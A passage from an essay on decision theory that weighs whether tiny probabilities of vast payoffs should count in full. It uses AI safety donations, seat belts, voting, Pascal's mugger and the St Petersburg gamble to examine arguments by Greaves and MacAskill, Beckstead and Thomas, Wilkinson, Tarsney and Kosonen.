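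| Action | Chance that it makes the difference |
|---|---|
| A career in AI safety, on the 2015 figures | 1 in 17,000 |
| $1 billion for AI safety (lower bound) | 1 in 100,000 |
| Wearing a seat belt for 500 miles | 1 in 3 million |
| Wearing a seat belt for one mile | about 1 in a billion |
| The Spaceguard Survey, for extinction only | 1 in 3 billion |
| $10,000 for AI safety | 1 in 10 billion |
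| Buying the pint in Balfour's pub | 1 in a quadrillion |
| Paying Bostrom's mugger | 1 in 10 quadrillion |

The philanthropist's odds are 100,000 times better than those in the pub, but 10,000 times worse than one in a million. At the same rate, a one-in-a-million chance of averting a catastrophe would require a gift of $100 million.

We can also use this rate to check the calculation for the team of five. If a career in AI safety costs $5 million in salary and overheads, then at this rate it has about a one-in-20-million chance of averting a catastrophe, whereas the 2015 figures gave one in 17,000. The estimates are compatible, because Greaves and MacAskill gave a lower bound they considered highly conservative. But the two figures differ by a factor of more than a thousand, and one in a million lies between them.

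Greaves and MacAskill conclude that if you are worried about fanaticism, the probabilities may be too small for an individual to act on but not for a society. Schmidt and Barrett similarly argue in *Longtermist Political Philosophy* (2023) that the standard case for longtermism may be more robust for institutions than for individuals. *Essays on Longtermism* (Greaves, Barrett and Thorstad 2025) includes that work and a later version of Greaves and MacAskill's paper.

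Greaves and MacAskill don't think that individuals are excused from acting, however. They are inclined to trust our intuition that the society should act and to distrust our intuitions about very small probabilities, which psychologists have found unreliable. That may be right, but it makes the cyclist's helmet less useful as evidence. The example relies on our intuition that it is reasonable to act on a one-in-a-million risk, which is also an intuition about a small probability.

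### Whether a vote is a mugging

Voting resembles donating more than wearing a seat belt does, because most of the benefit goes to other people. In a large election, the chance that one vote decides the result is roughly *k*/*n*, where *n* is the number of voters and *k* is between 1 and 10, depending on how close the election is. With 50 million voters and *k* equal to 5, the chance is one in ten million. Suppose a win for the better party would be worth $1,000 to each of those 50 million people. Your own expected gain from voting is then a hundredth of a cent, too little to justify the trip to the polling station, but the expected gain to everyone together is $5,000.

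If that is a good reason to vote, it can be reasonable to act on a probability well below one in a million. The argument would work just as well in a country with twice as many voters. Your chance of deciding the election would be half as large, but twice as many people would benefit, so the expected gain would still be $5,000. The stakes in this case grow only as fast as the probability shrinks, whereas in a mugging they grow faster.

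Many people vote for other reasons, though. A democracy works properly only if most people take part, and a voter may want to do her share whoever wins. Politicians also pay attention to each party's vote total when they decide what to do next, so a vote may have a very small effect that is nearly certain, as well as a very small chance of a large one. A donation to prevent extinction is less likely to have a small, nearly certain effect of this kind, because extinction doesn't come in degrees.

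Greaves and MacAskill discuss voting as a possible obligation, along with joining an important protest, reducing your carbon footprint and, for a Briton, fighting in the Second World War. In each case, the expected benefit to any particular person is tiny. They think that you are clearly required to act in at least some of these cases, and that the most natural explanation is how much is at stake overall.

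But they acknowledge an important difference, which a referee pointed out. Voting doesn't require anyone to give up the chance to save many identified people, but someone who spends $10,000 on AI safety research could have spent it on bednets, which at $4,000 a life would have saved two or three people.

### Cutting a precaution into small pieces

Almost any precaution can seem pointless when considered on its own, which gives the individual donor a good reply to anyone who says that small probabilities don't count.

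Suppose that cars seriously injure 2,000 pedestrians a year in a country of 70 million, that everyone crosses one road a day, and that not looking both ways makes an accident a hundred times more likely. Crossing once without looking then carries about an eight-in-a-million risk of serious injury. A person who ignored risks that small would never have a reason to look, and over sixty years of daily crossings would have roughly a one-in-six chance of being seriously injured.

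*Some thoughts on fanaticism*, an essay written in reply to Greaves and MacAskill, finds the same problem in their seat-belt examples. A driver who takes one-in-a-million chances seriously but ignores one-in-a-billion chances would agree that he should wear a seat belt for a 500-mile drive. But if he considered only the next mile at the start of each mile, he would decide each time that the risk was too small to bother with, and would drive all 500 miles without the belt. A lower threshold wouldn't help, because he could divide the journey into yards.

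The essay proposes judging the policy as a whole. The lifetime risk of dying in a car crash is about one in a hundred, which is too high to ignore, so the driver should decide once whether to make a habit of wearing a seat belt. The essay applies the same reasoning to donations. A $10 gift that seems too small to matter could be part of a strategy in which humanity spends a trillion dollars and reduces existential risk by a worthwhile amount. If that strategy is reasonable, the donor needn't worry that giving the $10 is a case of Pascal's mugging.

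It is wrong to ignore your part in a joint effort merely because it is small. Suppose a million people could prevent a catastrophe for certain if each gave up an evening, with each evening reducing the risk by one in a million. If they all stayed home because they thought one in a million was too small to count, they would suffer a catastrophe they could easily have prevented.

The same argument wouldn't help the mugger, even if he said that he had approached a million people and asked you to consider what all of you could achieve by paying. He either has magic powers or he doesn't, and if he doesn't, paying him achieves nothing, however many people do it. The chances add up for seat belts because the journeys are largely independent, so someone who is lucky on one may be unlucky on the next.

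AI safety research is somewhere between the two. More money pays for more researchers and more ideas, so the donations do add up, but they may also all fail for the same reason, for example because the problem is too hard to solve in time. On Greaves and MacAskill's lower bound, considering the full $1 billion together raises the probability of preventing a catastrophe from one in ten billion to one in 100,000. That is a large improvement, but it still leaves a 99.999% chance of preventing none. A law that makes everyone wear a seat belt is a safer bet. With three billion 500-mile journeys and a one-in-three-million chance of saving a life on each, it can be expected to save about a thousand lives and is practically certain to save some.

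It is also unclear who belongs to the joint effort. Petra Kosonen and other philosophers who study rules for ignoring tiny probabilities face the same question. A reader of *Some thoughts on fanaticism* objected that you have much more influence over your own future than over humanity's strategy. If you talk yourself out of wearing a seat belt today, you can use the same excuse tomorrow, which gives you a reason to wear it now. Your donation hardly affects what everyone else gives. The reader also asked whether the group should include the people causing the danger. The essay's author suggested counting everyone who takes the same action as you, perhaps on a different scale, but agreed that this was still vague.

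Another reader asked about someone who will travel 250 miles by car and 250 miles by bicycle in his life. If each risk is below his threshold but the two together are above it, should he wear both a seat belt and a helmet, or neither? The author was inclined to group together all decisions that might kill you. The reader then imagined everyone on Earth having to choose between a trivial inconvenience and a one-in-a-million chance of agony. If they all ignore chances that small, about 8,000 people will suffer it, which everyone agrees is worse than eight billion trivial inconveniences.

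The author was willing to say that these 8,000 people had chosen rationally and been unlucky, but was much more inclined to add the risks together if each person's inconvenience would protect somebody else. The second case applies to donors to AI safety research and pandemic preparedness, who are mainly protecting other people. But it is hard to know where to stop adding. If you add together everyone's decisions about everyone's welfare, hardly any risk is too small to count, and you end up behaving much like someone who maximises expected value.

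### What a seat belt costs

A simpler difference between wearing a seat belt and funding AI safety research is how much you have to give up. *Some thoughts on fanaticism* points out that fanaticism can require any sacrifice, whereas fastening a seat belt requires almost none. The essay compares fastening a seat belt to picking up a free lottery ticket from the ground. You might do that however bad the odds were, but it wouldn't follow that you should spend your savings on tickets.

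Defenders can reply that what matters is the size of the sacrifice relative to the possible benefit. The essay makes this comparison in a footnote. Suppose that $100 million could either buy a one-in-a-million chance of averting an AI catastrophe, and so saving 10¹⁴ future lives, or save 100,000 people from malaria for certain. (At $4,000 a life, it would save only 25,000.) The 100,000 lives are a billionth of the 10¹⁴, so the comparison with the seat belt is fair only if fastening one is about a billionth as bad as dying. The author's intuition is that it isn't, but the author doesn't much trust intuitions about such small numbers.

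If you have 55 years left to live, a billionth of that is just under two seconds, about how long it takes to fasten a seat belt. So the two cases match quite well, but only because the calculation includes 10¹⁴ future people, which is what the critics object to.

A career is a much larger stake than two seconds. Greaves and MacAskill imagine a graduate called Adam who could train as a development economist or as an AI safety researcher. They think he can expect to do more good in AI safety, for the same reasons that apply to the philanthropist's money. If Adam takes their advice, he gives up whatever he would have done for people in poor countries, and he will very probably never prevent a catastrophe.

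Some people would refuse to do that even if the odds were fairly good. If you accepted Pascal's wager, you would organise your life around a religion you don't believe in, and you might object to that even if you thought the religion had a 1% chance of being true. Adam might want to be reasonably confident that his life's work will have done some good, so he could give some of his money or time to long shots and spend most of it on something more reliable. He wouldn't be following expected value theory, but many people feel this way about their careers, and the seat-belt example doesn't show that they are mistaken.

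Other people spend their careers on research that may come to nothing. Cancer research is a popular example, but not a very close one, because treatments improve a little almost every year. A researcher at a leading institution therefore has a decent chance of contributing to an advance that helps patients. An AI safety researcher may find it harder to make a difference and to know whether she has made one.

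How unusual Adam's choice would be depends mostly on which estimate is right. If he has a one-in-17,000 chance of averting a catastrophe, he can reasonably say that people take precautions against much smaller risks, even if those precautions are usually less burdensome. If his chance is one in 20 million, the comparison with helmets and seat belts gives him little support. He would have to argue that he should be judged as part of a joint effort, or that even a tiny probability should be given its full weight.

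## The case that tiny probabilities should count in full

Some philosophers would say that Adam doesn't need to compare his odds with a cyclist's. If a one-in-20-million chance of averting a catastrophe has the highest expected value of anything he could do, he has enough reason to take it, and he still would at much longer odds if the payoff were larger to match. On this view, the argument for AI safety research may well resemble a mugging, but that doesn't count against it, because fanaticism is true, or at least denying it requires believing something even stranger.

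Fanaticism is counterintuitive. In *Against Anti-Fanaticism*, Tarsney (2023) imagines a choice between a hundred years of good life for certain and a gamble that gives you a one-in-10¹⁰⁰ chance of an even better life and otherwise kills you immediately. He expects most of us to prefer the hundred years, however wonderful the better life might be. Defenders of fanaticism can admit that this seems like the right choice. They argue that the same people hold other convictions that they would be even less willing to give up, and that those convictions imply taking the gamble.

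### Fifty thousand trades with the devil

Beckstead and Thomas (2023), in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, ask you to imagine that you are on your deathbed. There is no afterlife, but God gives you a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to swap it for a ticket that gives you ten years with probability 0.999. That seems an excellent trade, so you accept. He next offers a hundred years with probability 0.999², and each further swap multiplies the years by ten and the probability by 0.999.

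| Swaps | Years of happy life | Chance of getting them |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | certain |
| 1 | 10 | 99.9% |
| 2 | 100 | 99.8% |
| 693 | 10⁶⁹³ | about 1 in 2 |
| 13,809 | 10¹³'⁸⁰⁹ | about 1 in a million |
| 36,823 | 10³⁶'⁸²³ | about 1 in 10 quadrillion |
| 50,000 | 10⁵⁰'⁰⁰⁰ | about 2 in 10²² |

After 36,823 swaps, your odds of surviving are the same as the odds Pascal gave Bostrom's mugger, and after 50,000 you will almost certainly be dead by morning. Yet each swap multiplied your expected years by 9.99, and none seemed like a mistake.

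If you think the last ticket is no better than the first, you have to say that at least one swap wasn't an improvement, even if you can't say which. This is because "better than" seems to be transitive, which means that if A is better than B and B is better than C, then A is better than C. If every swap had been an improvement, the last ticket would have been better than the first.

The argument still works if you think that ten times as many years is too few at some step, because the devil can offer more. If at every step some number of years would make up for the slightly lower chance, he can offer that number, and a series of improvements again takes you from a guaranteed year to odds of 2 in 10²². For you to reject the last ticket whatever it promises, there has to be a step at which *no* number of years would compensate you for multiplying your chance by 0.999. The devil could also multiply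 your chance by 0.999999 each time and make more trades, and you would still have to refuse one of them however many years it offered.

Beckstead and Thomas call a theory timid if it implies such a refusal, and reckless if it implies fanaticism or something very close to it. The only other option is to deny transitivity. You could then prefer every ticket to the one before it and still prefer the first to the last, but a devil who charged a small fee for each exchange could keep you trading in a circle until you had nothing left. Philosophers call such a series of trades a money pump. Beckstead and Thomas don't favour denying transitivity, but they think it reasonable to take the option more seriously after seeing the alternatives.

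### What a refusal costs

Refusing a swap may sound prudent if you already have an excellent chance of 10⁶⁰⁰ happy years. Beckstead and Thomas therefore consider a case where the starting chance is poor.

Suppose a raffle gives you a 10% chance of activating a machine that will save 1,000 people. An engineer offers to modify the machine so that it saves 10,000 people, but the new version has a 1% failure rate, and when it fails it saves only 999. You would surely accept. A second modification raises the 10,000 to 100,000 and lowers the 999 to 998, and you would accept that too. After a thousand such modifications, the machine saves 10¹⁰⁰³ people when it works and nobody when it fails. You now have a 9.9% chance of saving 10¹⁰⁰³ people instead of a 10% chance of saving 1,000.

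If every modification was an improvement, the final machine is better than the original. A theory that is timid about this case implies that it isn't, and every timid theory implies the same about some similar case. Anyone who accepts such a theory must therefore reject one of the modifications, which means giving up a 9.9% chance of saving ten times as many people to avoid a 0.1% chance of saving one fewer. The extra people are still people, though someone who thinks that value has a ceiling could say that they hardly matter once the machine saves 10⁶⁰⁰.

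Wilkinson, in *In defence of fanaticism*, uses a similar sequence but doesn't rely on it. He admits that a reader could deny that a larger payoff can always make up for a lower probability, and might find that easier than accepting fanaticism. He also questions how far we should trust the intuition that fanaticism is absurd. In the studies he cites, jurors were as likely to convict on fingerprint evidence with a one-in-100 chance of a false match as with a one-in-a-million chance. Many people judged an operation with a 1% risk of permanent harm to be no worse than one with no risk, and some would pay nothing to insure against a 1% chance of catastrophic loss.

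These people were wrong to ignore a 1% risk, but that doesn't mean they would be wrong to ignore a chance of 2 in 10²². The studies weaken the intuition against the last ticket, but they don't give you any reason to want the ticket. The devil's swaps also depend on intuitions about probability, which a sceptic could distrust for the same reason.

Wilkinson's next argument is about the scale of the stakes. Suppose someone thinks that, at odds of 2 in 10²², no payoff is better than saving a thousand people for certain, but some payoff *V* is better than saving one person for certain. If both options in the second choice are multiplied by a thousand, she has to choose between 1,000*V* at the same odds and saving a thousand people for certain. She must now prefer the certain option, although the two choices have the same structure. The thousandth rescue doesn't seem to be worth less than the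 first, even if a thousandth apple may be worth less to you than the first one.

She could avoid the reversal by saying that no payoff at those odds, however large, is better than even the smallest sure benefit, such as curing one headache. But then she can't also say that a larger payoff can always make up for a slight drop in probability, or the devil could build his sequence again. There must be two probabilities, as close together as you like, such that no payoff at the lower one is better than even the smallest benefit at the higher one. If the lower probability were one in a million, a one-in-a-million chance of saving everybody would be no better than a 1.0000001-in-a-million chance of curing the headache.

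Fanatics also face a sharp break, at zero, since raising a probability from zero to one in 10¹⁰⁰ can change which option is best if the payoff is large enough. Wilkinson thinks this is less troubling, because the impossible and the possible differ in kind. That seems fair in principle, but hardly anyone could say whether the probability they give to a wild story is one in 10¹⁰⁰ or zero, and a fanatic's choice may depend on the answer.

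### Ancient Egypt and distant galaxies

The argument Wilkinson takes most seriously comes from a dispute about population. Some philosophers hold that a population is better the higher its average welfare. If so, whether it is good to have a child depends partly on whether the child will be happier than the average person who has ever lived, so you may need to find out how happy the ancient Egyptians were. This seems absurd, since nothing you do affects them. Philosophers call this the Egyptology objection, and Wilkinson argues that anyone who rejects fanaticism faces a version of it.

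Beckstead and Thomas have a case that makes the connection easier to see. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a distant galaxy contains 1,000 happy people, and you can't affect whether it does. You can choose between two plans for our own galaxy:

- Plan A creates a quadrillion happy people here if the distant people exist, and nobody otherwise.
- Plan B has a one-in-10-trillion chance of creating 1,000 happy people here, and can succeed only if the distant people don't exist.

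Plan A has a trillion times Plan B's chance of success and would create a trillion times as many people, so it is obviously better. But if we count the people in both galaxies, Plan B gives a 10.00000000001% chance that 1,000 people exist, while Plan A gives a 10% chance that slightly more than a quadrillion do. Under a timid theory, for some numbers like these, the slightly higher probability matters more than any increase in the payoff, so Plan A is not better. If the other galaxy were certain to be empty, the same theory could rank Plan A higher. Its ranking of plans for our galaxy therefore depends on people we will never meet or influence.

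You could try to avoid this problem by evaluating only the difference your action makes and leaving out the distant people. Beckstead and Thomas mention this proposal but cite separate objections to it.

Wilkinson's version replaces the distant galaxy with background uncertainty, which is uncertainty about how much value the world contains regardless of what you do. Suppose you can either do a modest amount of good *v* for certain or take a tiny chance ε of doing an enormous amount *V*. The background value may fall short of any given target for the world's total value, past events included. The sure good closes that gap only if it is *v* or less, while the gamble, if it succeeds, closes any gap up to *V*.

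If your uncertainty about the past is wide enough, the background is very unlikely to fall in the narrow band just below the target. The chance that it does is smaller than even ε times the chance of falling short. For suitable background uncertainty and a large enough *V*, the gamble is at least as likely as the sure good to reach any given target, and more likely to reach some. The principle of stochastic dominance then implies the gamble is better. Very few decision theorists reject this principle, and it doesn't assume expected value theory. So someone who rejects fanaticism may have to prefer the sure good when she knows what happened in ancient Egypt, and the gamble when she doesn't.

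Wilkinson also raises what he calls the Indology objection. Suppose the uncertainty is about how good life was in the Bronze Age Indus Valley civilisation, and years of research would tell you exactly. Suppose you also accept that adding a fixed amount of past value to both options can't change which is better. You then know that, whatever the research reveals, you will conclude that the gamble is no better than the sure good. But today you have to judge the gamble better. It seems irrational to need years of research to reach a conclusion you can already foresee.

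This matters in practice if real people have enough background uncertainty. Wilkinson cites Tarsney's argument that they do, because we know so little about how many inhabited planets there are. The argument covers a wide range of choices in which the gamble has at least a one-in-a-billion chance of success, and probably many with worse odds. Greaves and MacAskill's estimate for $1 billion of AI safety spending is well above one in a billion, while the philanthropist's one in ten billion is just below it.

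### Selling the future in small pieces

You can reject fanaticism without accepting anti-fanaticism, which says that in at least some cases you must refuse a gamble with a tiny chance of winning, however large the payoff. Tarsney argues that nobody can fully satisfy the intuitions behind anti-fanaticism.

Tarsney points out that practical choices seldom involve a simple gamble between almost certain failure and a tiny chance of success. Humanity will probably have some middling chance of surviving whatever you do, and a donation raises that chance by a tiny amount, just as a vote slightly raises a candidate's chance of winning. Yet someone who finds it fanatical to give up a sure benefit for a one-in-a-million chance of a vast future will probably think the same about giving it up to raise the chance from 50% to 50.0001%. He therefore thinks that anti-fanaticism has to cover small differences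 in probability too if it is to capture the intuition.

But small differences in probability add up. Suppose humanity is certain to have a future containing 10¹⁴ people, and someone can save 1,000 people now each time she lowers the chance of that future by one in a million. If she thinks a one-in-a-million difference can never outweigh 1,000 sure rescues, she will make the trade, and she will make it again when the chance is 99.9999%. After a million trades, she has saved a billion people and that future has no chance of happening. She preferred every trade to refusing it, but together they gave up 10¹⁴ certain lives to save 10⁹.

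Tarsney shows that a general form of anti-fanaticism conflicts with three principles that are very hard to deny: preferences shouldn't run in a circle, a certain better outcome is preferable to a certain worse one, and any outcome could be better or worse than it is. The woman who sells the future can't satisfy all three. She prefers each sale to no sale, but she must also prefer the original future to what she ends up with, unless she says no future could be better than a billion rescues.

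This supports fanaticism only in part, because it shows that small differences in probability must sometimes outweigh guaranteed benefits, but not that they must do so however small the difference or large the benefit. Tarsney himself would allow preferences that are neither fanatical nor anti-fanatical.

People who remain undecided may not be able to stay neutral, however. Beckstead and Thomas consider someone who is unsure which theory of value is true and who handles this uncertainty by maximising expected utility, as many philosophers recommend. If she also respects any judgement on which all her theories agree, her own utility function has to be a weighted sum of the functions that the theories use:

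*u* = α₁*u*₁ + α₂*u*₂ + … + αₙ*u*ₙ,

where every weight is positive. If just one of these functions has no upper limit, then, barring some exceptional cases, neither has the sum. She has to behave like a fanatic even if she gives fanatical theories almost no credence. You could take this as a reason to be a fanatic or, just as reasonably, as a reason not to treat moral uncertainty in this way. Letting one improbable theory dictate all your choices looks rather like being mugged by a philosopher.

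### Whether a fanatic pays the mugger

One reader of an online summary of Wilkinson's paper assumed that if he gave the mugger's speech to a philosopher who defends fanaticism, the philosopher would keep the wallet. The reader asked what argument justified this.

A fanatic can answer that Pascal was right to pay in the case as Bostrom describes it, where the chance of the mugger keeping his promise really is one in 10 quadrillion and stays there however much he promises. You can believe this and still never hand your wallet to a stranger, because you doubt that any actual stranger meets those conditions.

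You can be a fanatic about morality without being one about your own life. Bradley Monton, who thinks we should ignore very small probabilities, argues that you live only once and won't face enough long shots for the wins to make up for the losses. Wilkinson grants that this has force when only your own life is at stake. He finds it less convincing in morality because many people's choices affect how well the world goes. If they all take good long shots that don't depend on the same fact, some should eventually succeed. A moral fanatic could therefore turn down the mugger's offer of a thousand quadrillion happy days for himself. But the mugger could offer those days to other people instead, and Yudkowsky's stranger was already threatening other people.

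Some people who accept fanaticism would refuse to pay the mugger because paying would invite more muggings. An expected value calculation can include the cost of those muggings, but that cost is finite, and the mugger can promise enough to outweigh it. To refuse on these grounds, a fanatic needs an additional principle about people who exploit how others make decisions, and that principle isn't part of expected value theory.

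A simpler answer is that Pascal could spend his ten livres on something else, such as scientific research, which also has a chance of doing an enormous amount of good and has more evidence behind it. A fanatic who believes research is the better bet will refuse the mugger as he would any bad investment. But this answer works only if he still believes that however large a payoff the mugger names.

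### The St Petersburg gamble

Fanatics have a more serious problem with the St Petersburg gamble, which mathematicians have discussed since the eighteenth century. You flip a fair coin until it lands heads. If this first happens on flip *n*, you win 2ⁿ happy days. The expected value is

½ × 2 + ¼ × 4 + ⅛ × 8 + … = 1 + 1 + 1 + … = ∞.

Half the time you win two days of life, and the chance of winning more than a thousand days is only one in 512. You might win a very long life, but every possible prize is finite and therefore worth less than the gamble's expected value, which is infinite.

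Suppose Pascal owns a ticket for this gamble, and a dealer owns a ticket for an identical gamble with its own coin. Before either flips, the dealer offers to swap tickets if Pascal also gives up one happy day. Pascal declines, because the tickets give the same chances of the same prizes. He then flips his coin and wins some number of days. However large that number is, it is finite, while the dealer's ticket still has infinite expected value. So when the dealer offers the ticket in exchange for Pascal's prize plus 100 days, Pascal agrees. He ends up with the ticket he could have had earlier, but has given up 100 extra days instead of one.

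This is also a money pump, because Pascal loses however his coin lands and so could have predicted the loss before the first flip. The dealer can return with a new ticket as soon as this one pays out, and Pascal will give up his winnings again, so he never keeps a prize as long as the dealer keeps returning.

Beckstead and Thomas point out that such preferences violate the principle that if one gamble is better than every possible outcome of another, it should be better than the other gamble. The dealer's ticket is better than every prize Pascal could win but no better than Pascal's ticket. This counts against maximising expected value without a limit, because the trick works only if the prizes keep doubling in value forever. If value had a ceiling, some of the prizes would be worth more than the dealer's ticket, and Pascal would keep them.

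Giving up expected value theory doesn't free a fanatic from the conclusion that some gamble is better than every prize it could award. Given any first prize, fanaticism says that some second prize is so good that a ½ chance of it is better than the first for certain, that some third prize is so good that a ¼ chance of it is better than the second for certain, and so on. A gamble could then offer a ½ chance of the second prize, a ¼ chance of the third, a ⅛ chance of the fourth, and so on without end. This gamble is at least as good as any one of those chances alone, and each of those chances is better than getting the previous prize for certain. So the gamble is better than every prize it could award. The fanatic could deny this only by saying that a gamble can be worse than another even though it turns out at least as well whatever happens.

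He might reply that nobody can run such a gamble. If the dealer can give at most 2⁴⁰ days, which is about three billion years, the ticket's expected value falls from infinity to 41 days. Pascal would then keep any prize of 64 days or more, and the pump would soon stop. This is a good answer to any real dealer. But Pascal paid the mugger because he couldn't rule out unlimited powers, and he can't do so here either. If he thinks there is a one-in-10¹⁰⁰ chance that the dealer can give any prize, the ticket's expected value is still infinite.

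Pascal could also decide before the first flip to keep whatever he won, and stick to that plan. The dealer would then get nothing from him. But after winning his two days, he would have to turn down an offer of higher expected value, so he would no longer be maximising expected value at each choice. Or he could accept the whole result and say that principles we learned from ordinary gambles fail when there are infinitely many possible prizes. Beckstead and Thomas consider the problem a serious objection to recklessness, but not a decisive one, because timidity has problems too.

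The St Petersburg gamble also weakens the argument from distant galaxies. That argument assumes that if one gamble is better than another, it remains better when you add the same distant events to both. Russell shows that this principle can't be true in general if stochastic dominance is. Let W be a gamble that creates 2ⁿ happy people with the St Petersburg probabilities. X and Y have the same probabilities but create one fewer person in each case, so W is better than either. The principle then implies that W here plus W in a distant galaxy is better than X here plus Y there.

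But Russell links the gambles with an extra coin flip. If the coin lands heads, X creates one person and Y creates one fewer than twice as many as W. If it lands tails, X and Y swap. Each gamble still has the probabilities it should have, but together they always create twice as many people as W. W in both galaxies also creates twice as many, so the better pair and the worse pair always have the same total.

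Russell shows that weaker versions of the principle can still support fanaticism if some other assumptions are strengthened. He finds neither Beckstead and Thomas's galaxy argument nor Wilkinson's Indology argument persuasive as it stands, and he thinks all the remaining consistent views are very strange. Wilkinson's *Egyptology and Fanaticism* replies that the premises of an Egyptology argument can survive Russell's objections. Those objections don't affect arguments against timidity that make no use of distant events, such as the one about the machine.

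### What fanaticism would justify

If fanaticism is true, nobody can dismiss pandemic preparedness or AI safety research merely because the chance of making a difference is small. But it doesn't follow that the payoff of any given project is large enough to make up for that small chance.

Getting from fanaticism to a donation therefore requires expected value theory or something close to it. With 10¹⁴ future people at stake, the philanthropist's one-in-ten-billion chance is worth 10,000 lives, compared with two or three from bednets. If the chance were one in 10¹⁵, it would be worth a tenth of a life, and bednets would be the better choice. Expected value theory would favour the donation again if the future contained 10³² people, so counting tiny probabilities in full supports the projects at any odds only if the future can be large enough to compensate.

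The same reasoning supports the pint in Balfour's pub, the research into minds made of exotic matter in Wilkinson's example, and any other scheme with a nonzero chance of a large enough payoff. A longtermist who defends AI safety research this way can't object to a rival project for being far-fetched. He can only compare their expected values, and the far-fetched project may have the higher one.

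Infinite payoffs make this worse because, as Beckstead and Thomas show, a reckless person must prefer any chance of one, however small, to any finite good. Current cosmology doesn't rule such payoffs out, so in theory they could take priority over everything else, including the 10¹⁴ people. Longtermist projects might still be justified. If anyone ever achieves something infinitely good, a flourishing civilisation far in the future will probably be the one to do it, so preventing extinction may be the best strategy for infinite payoffs as well as finite ones.

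The reasons for acting would still be peculiar. The main reason to give up smoking, for example, would be to live until somebody discovers how to make your life infinitely good, and avoiding lung cancer would be a minor consideration. Beckstead and Thomas also imagine that our descendants have reached the limits of technology and are almost sure that no infinite payoff is possible. These descendants could use their resources to build a utopia. If they were fanatics, they would probably devote nearly everything to looking for the infinite payoff instead, for as long as they couldn't completely rule it out.

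## The case for giving tiny probabilities less weight

Barrett, in *In Defence of Moderation*, defends giving tiny probabilities only limited weight. He offers classical mechanics as an example of a theory that breaks down at the extremes, since it works well for footballs and bridges but fails for extremely light or fast objects. Expected value theory may be another. Its sensible advice about insurance and lottery tickets is only weak evidence that it gives sensible advice about muggers. Barrett thinks the usual objections to his view either apply only to its less plausible versions or are also problems for fanatics.

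Philosophers have proposed several rules of this kind, and most of them would let Pascal keep his wallet in the alley. But a rule that protects Pascal might also tell donors to keep their money. To find out, we can apply each rule to the same three choices:

- $1 billion for AI safety has a 10⁻⁵ chance of averting a catastrophe. Spent on bednets, it would save 250,000 people.
- $10,000 for AI safety has a 10⁻¹⁰ chance. Spent on bednets, it would save two or three people.
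- The £2 pint in Balfour's pub has a 10⁻¹⁵ chance. Spent on bednets, £2 would save about 0.0007 of a life.

Suppose 10¹⁴ people will live in the future if humanity survives. Expected value theory then favours the long shot over the bednets in all three cases.

### Ignoring small probabilities

The simplest rule is to treat any probability below some threshold as zero. Kosonen (2022), in *Tiny Probabilities of Vast Value*, traces this idea to the eighteenth-century mathematician Nicolaus Bernoulli, who wrote that very improbable cases "must be neglected and counted for nulls". Philosophers call this rule probability discounting, or Nicolausian discounting. Smith (2014) argued that following it is rationally permissible, and Monton (2019) argued that we should follow it.

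Monton's main reason for discounting, apart from his point that you live only once, is that it avoids fanaticism. It also gives the St Petersburg gamble a finite value. If Pascal ignored every prize with a probability below Monton's threshold of one in 2 quadrillion, he would count only the first fifty flips. The ticket would then be worth about 50 happy days to him instead of infinitely many.

In an interview, *Longtermism and Tiny Probabilities*, Kosonen compares Monton's threshold with two much older ones. The naturalist Buffon chose 1 in 10,000 because that was a 56-year-old man's chance of dying on a given day, which reasonable people ignore. Condorcet reasoned similarly and arrived at 1 in 144,768. Monton's threshold is 1 in 2 quadrillion, roughly the chance that a fair coin lands heads 51 times in a row. Monton thinks different people can reasonably choose different thresholds.

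These thresholds lead to very different decisions. The $1 billion programme has a one in 100,000 chance of success, which Buffon would ignore but Condorcet would count. Both would ignore the chance that the $10,000 gift or the pint makes a difference. Monton would count all three. He would buy the pint but refuse Bostrom's mugger, because his threshold lies between the pint's one in a quadrillion and the mugger's one in 10 quadrillion.

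He could raise his threshold to one in 100 trillion, which would let him refuse the pint and still make the $10,000 gift. But it's hard to see what would justify that number except that it gives the answer he wants. Buffon at least had a reason that had nothing to do with muggers or AI, although it wasn't a very good one, because a man who ignores a one-in-10,000 risk of death every day is ignoring a risk of about 3.6% a year.

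### What counts as one outcome

Even if everyone agreed on a threshold, they would still have to agree on which probability to compare with it. Kosonen cites an estimate by Toby Ord, a philosopher who works on existential risk, of a one-in-30 chance that an engineered pandemic will cause an existential catastrophe in the next hundred years. Nobody would ignore a risk that large, but she points out that the chance of such a catastrophe between 1 and 2 pm on 4 January 2055 is tiny. If the risk is the same in every hour of the century, that chance is about one in 26 million. Someone with Condorcet's threshold could ignore the risk in that hour, then in the next, and eventually in the whole century. Monton could do the same by dividing the century into intervals shorter than 50 microseconds.

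Kosonen says that ignoring a large risk on these grounds would be mad. One solution is to treat equally good outcomes as the same outcome. But if each second of civilisation adds a little value, extinction at 1:30 is slightly worse than extinction at 1:31, so the two still count as different outcomes.

Tail discounting avoids this problem. You arrange the possible outcomes of an action from worst to best, ignore a small amount of probability at each end, such as the worst 0.01% and the best 0.01%, and evaluate the rest in the normal way. How finely you divide the outcomes doesn't matter, because the amount of probability you ignore is fixed.

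Tail discounting helps Pascal in the alley. A thousand quadrillion happy days is by far the best thing that could happen to him, and its probability is well below 0.01%, so he ignores it. But tail discounting doesn't help him in the pub. Suppose humanity has a 1% chance of dying out this century and a 99% chance of surviving. Neither outcome is rare enough to ignore, so a tail discounter counts any change in their probabilities in full, including the 10⁻¹⁵ that the pint might contribute. Tarsney observes that tail discounting is just as fanatical as ordinary expected value theory about lowering a risk of this size.

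A discounter can refuse the pint only by ignoring small *changes* in probability as well as improbable outcomes. But someone who always ignores small changes will, like the woman in Tarsney's example, accept a series of trades that each lower the probability of humanity's future by one in a million, until there is no chance left.

Discounting can also lead someone to pay twice only to return to her original choice. Suppose a person with Condorcet's threshold would rather fund the $1 billion programme than save 250,000 people with bednets, but will receive the money only if a coin lands heads. Before the toss, the programme has a one-in-200,000 chance of averting a catastrophe, which is too small for her to count, so she pays a small fee to commit the money to bednets. If the coin lands heads, the programme's chance is one in 100,000 again, and she pays another fee to switch back. Kosonen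 examines several ways a discounter might avoid such money pumps and finds that each either fails or has other consequences that are hard to accept.

### Whether a discounter can be a longtermist

Kosonen therefore has serious doubts about discounting, but she doesn't think longtermists need to refute it. In *Tiny probabilities and the value of the far future* (2023), she argues that even someone who ignores very small probabilities should give priority to the far future, and she considers three arguments to the contrary.

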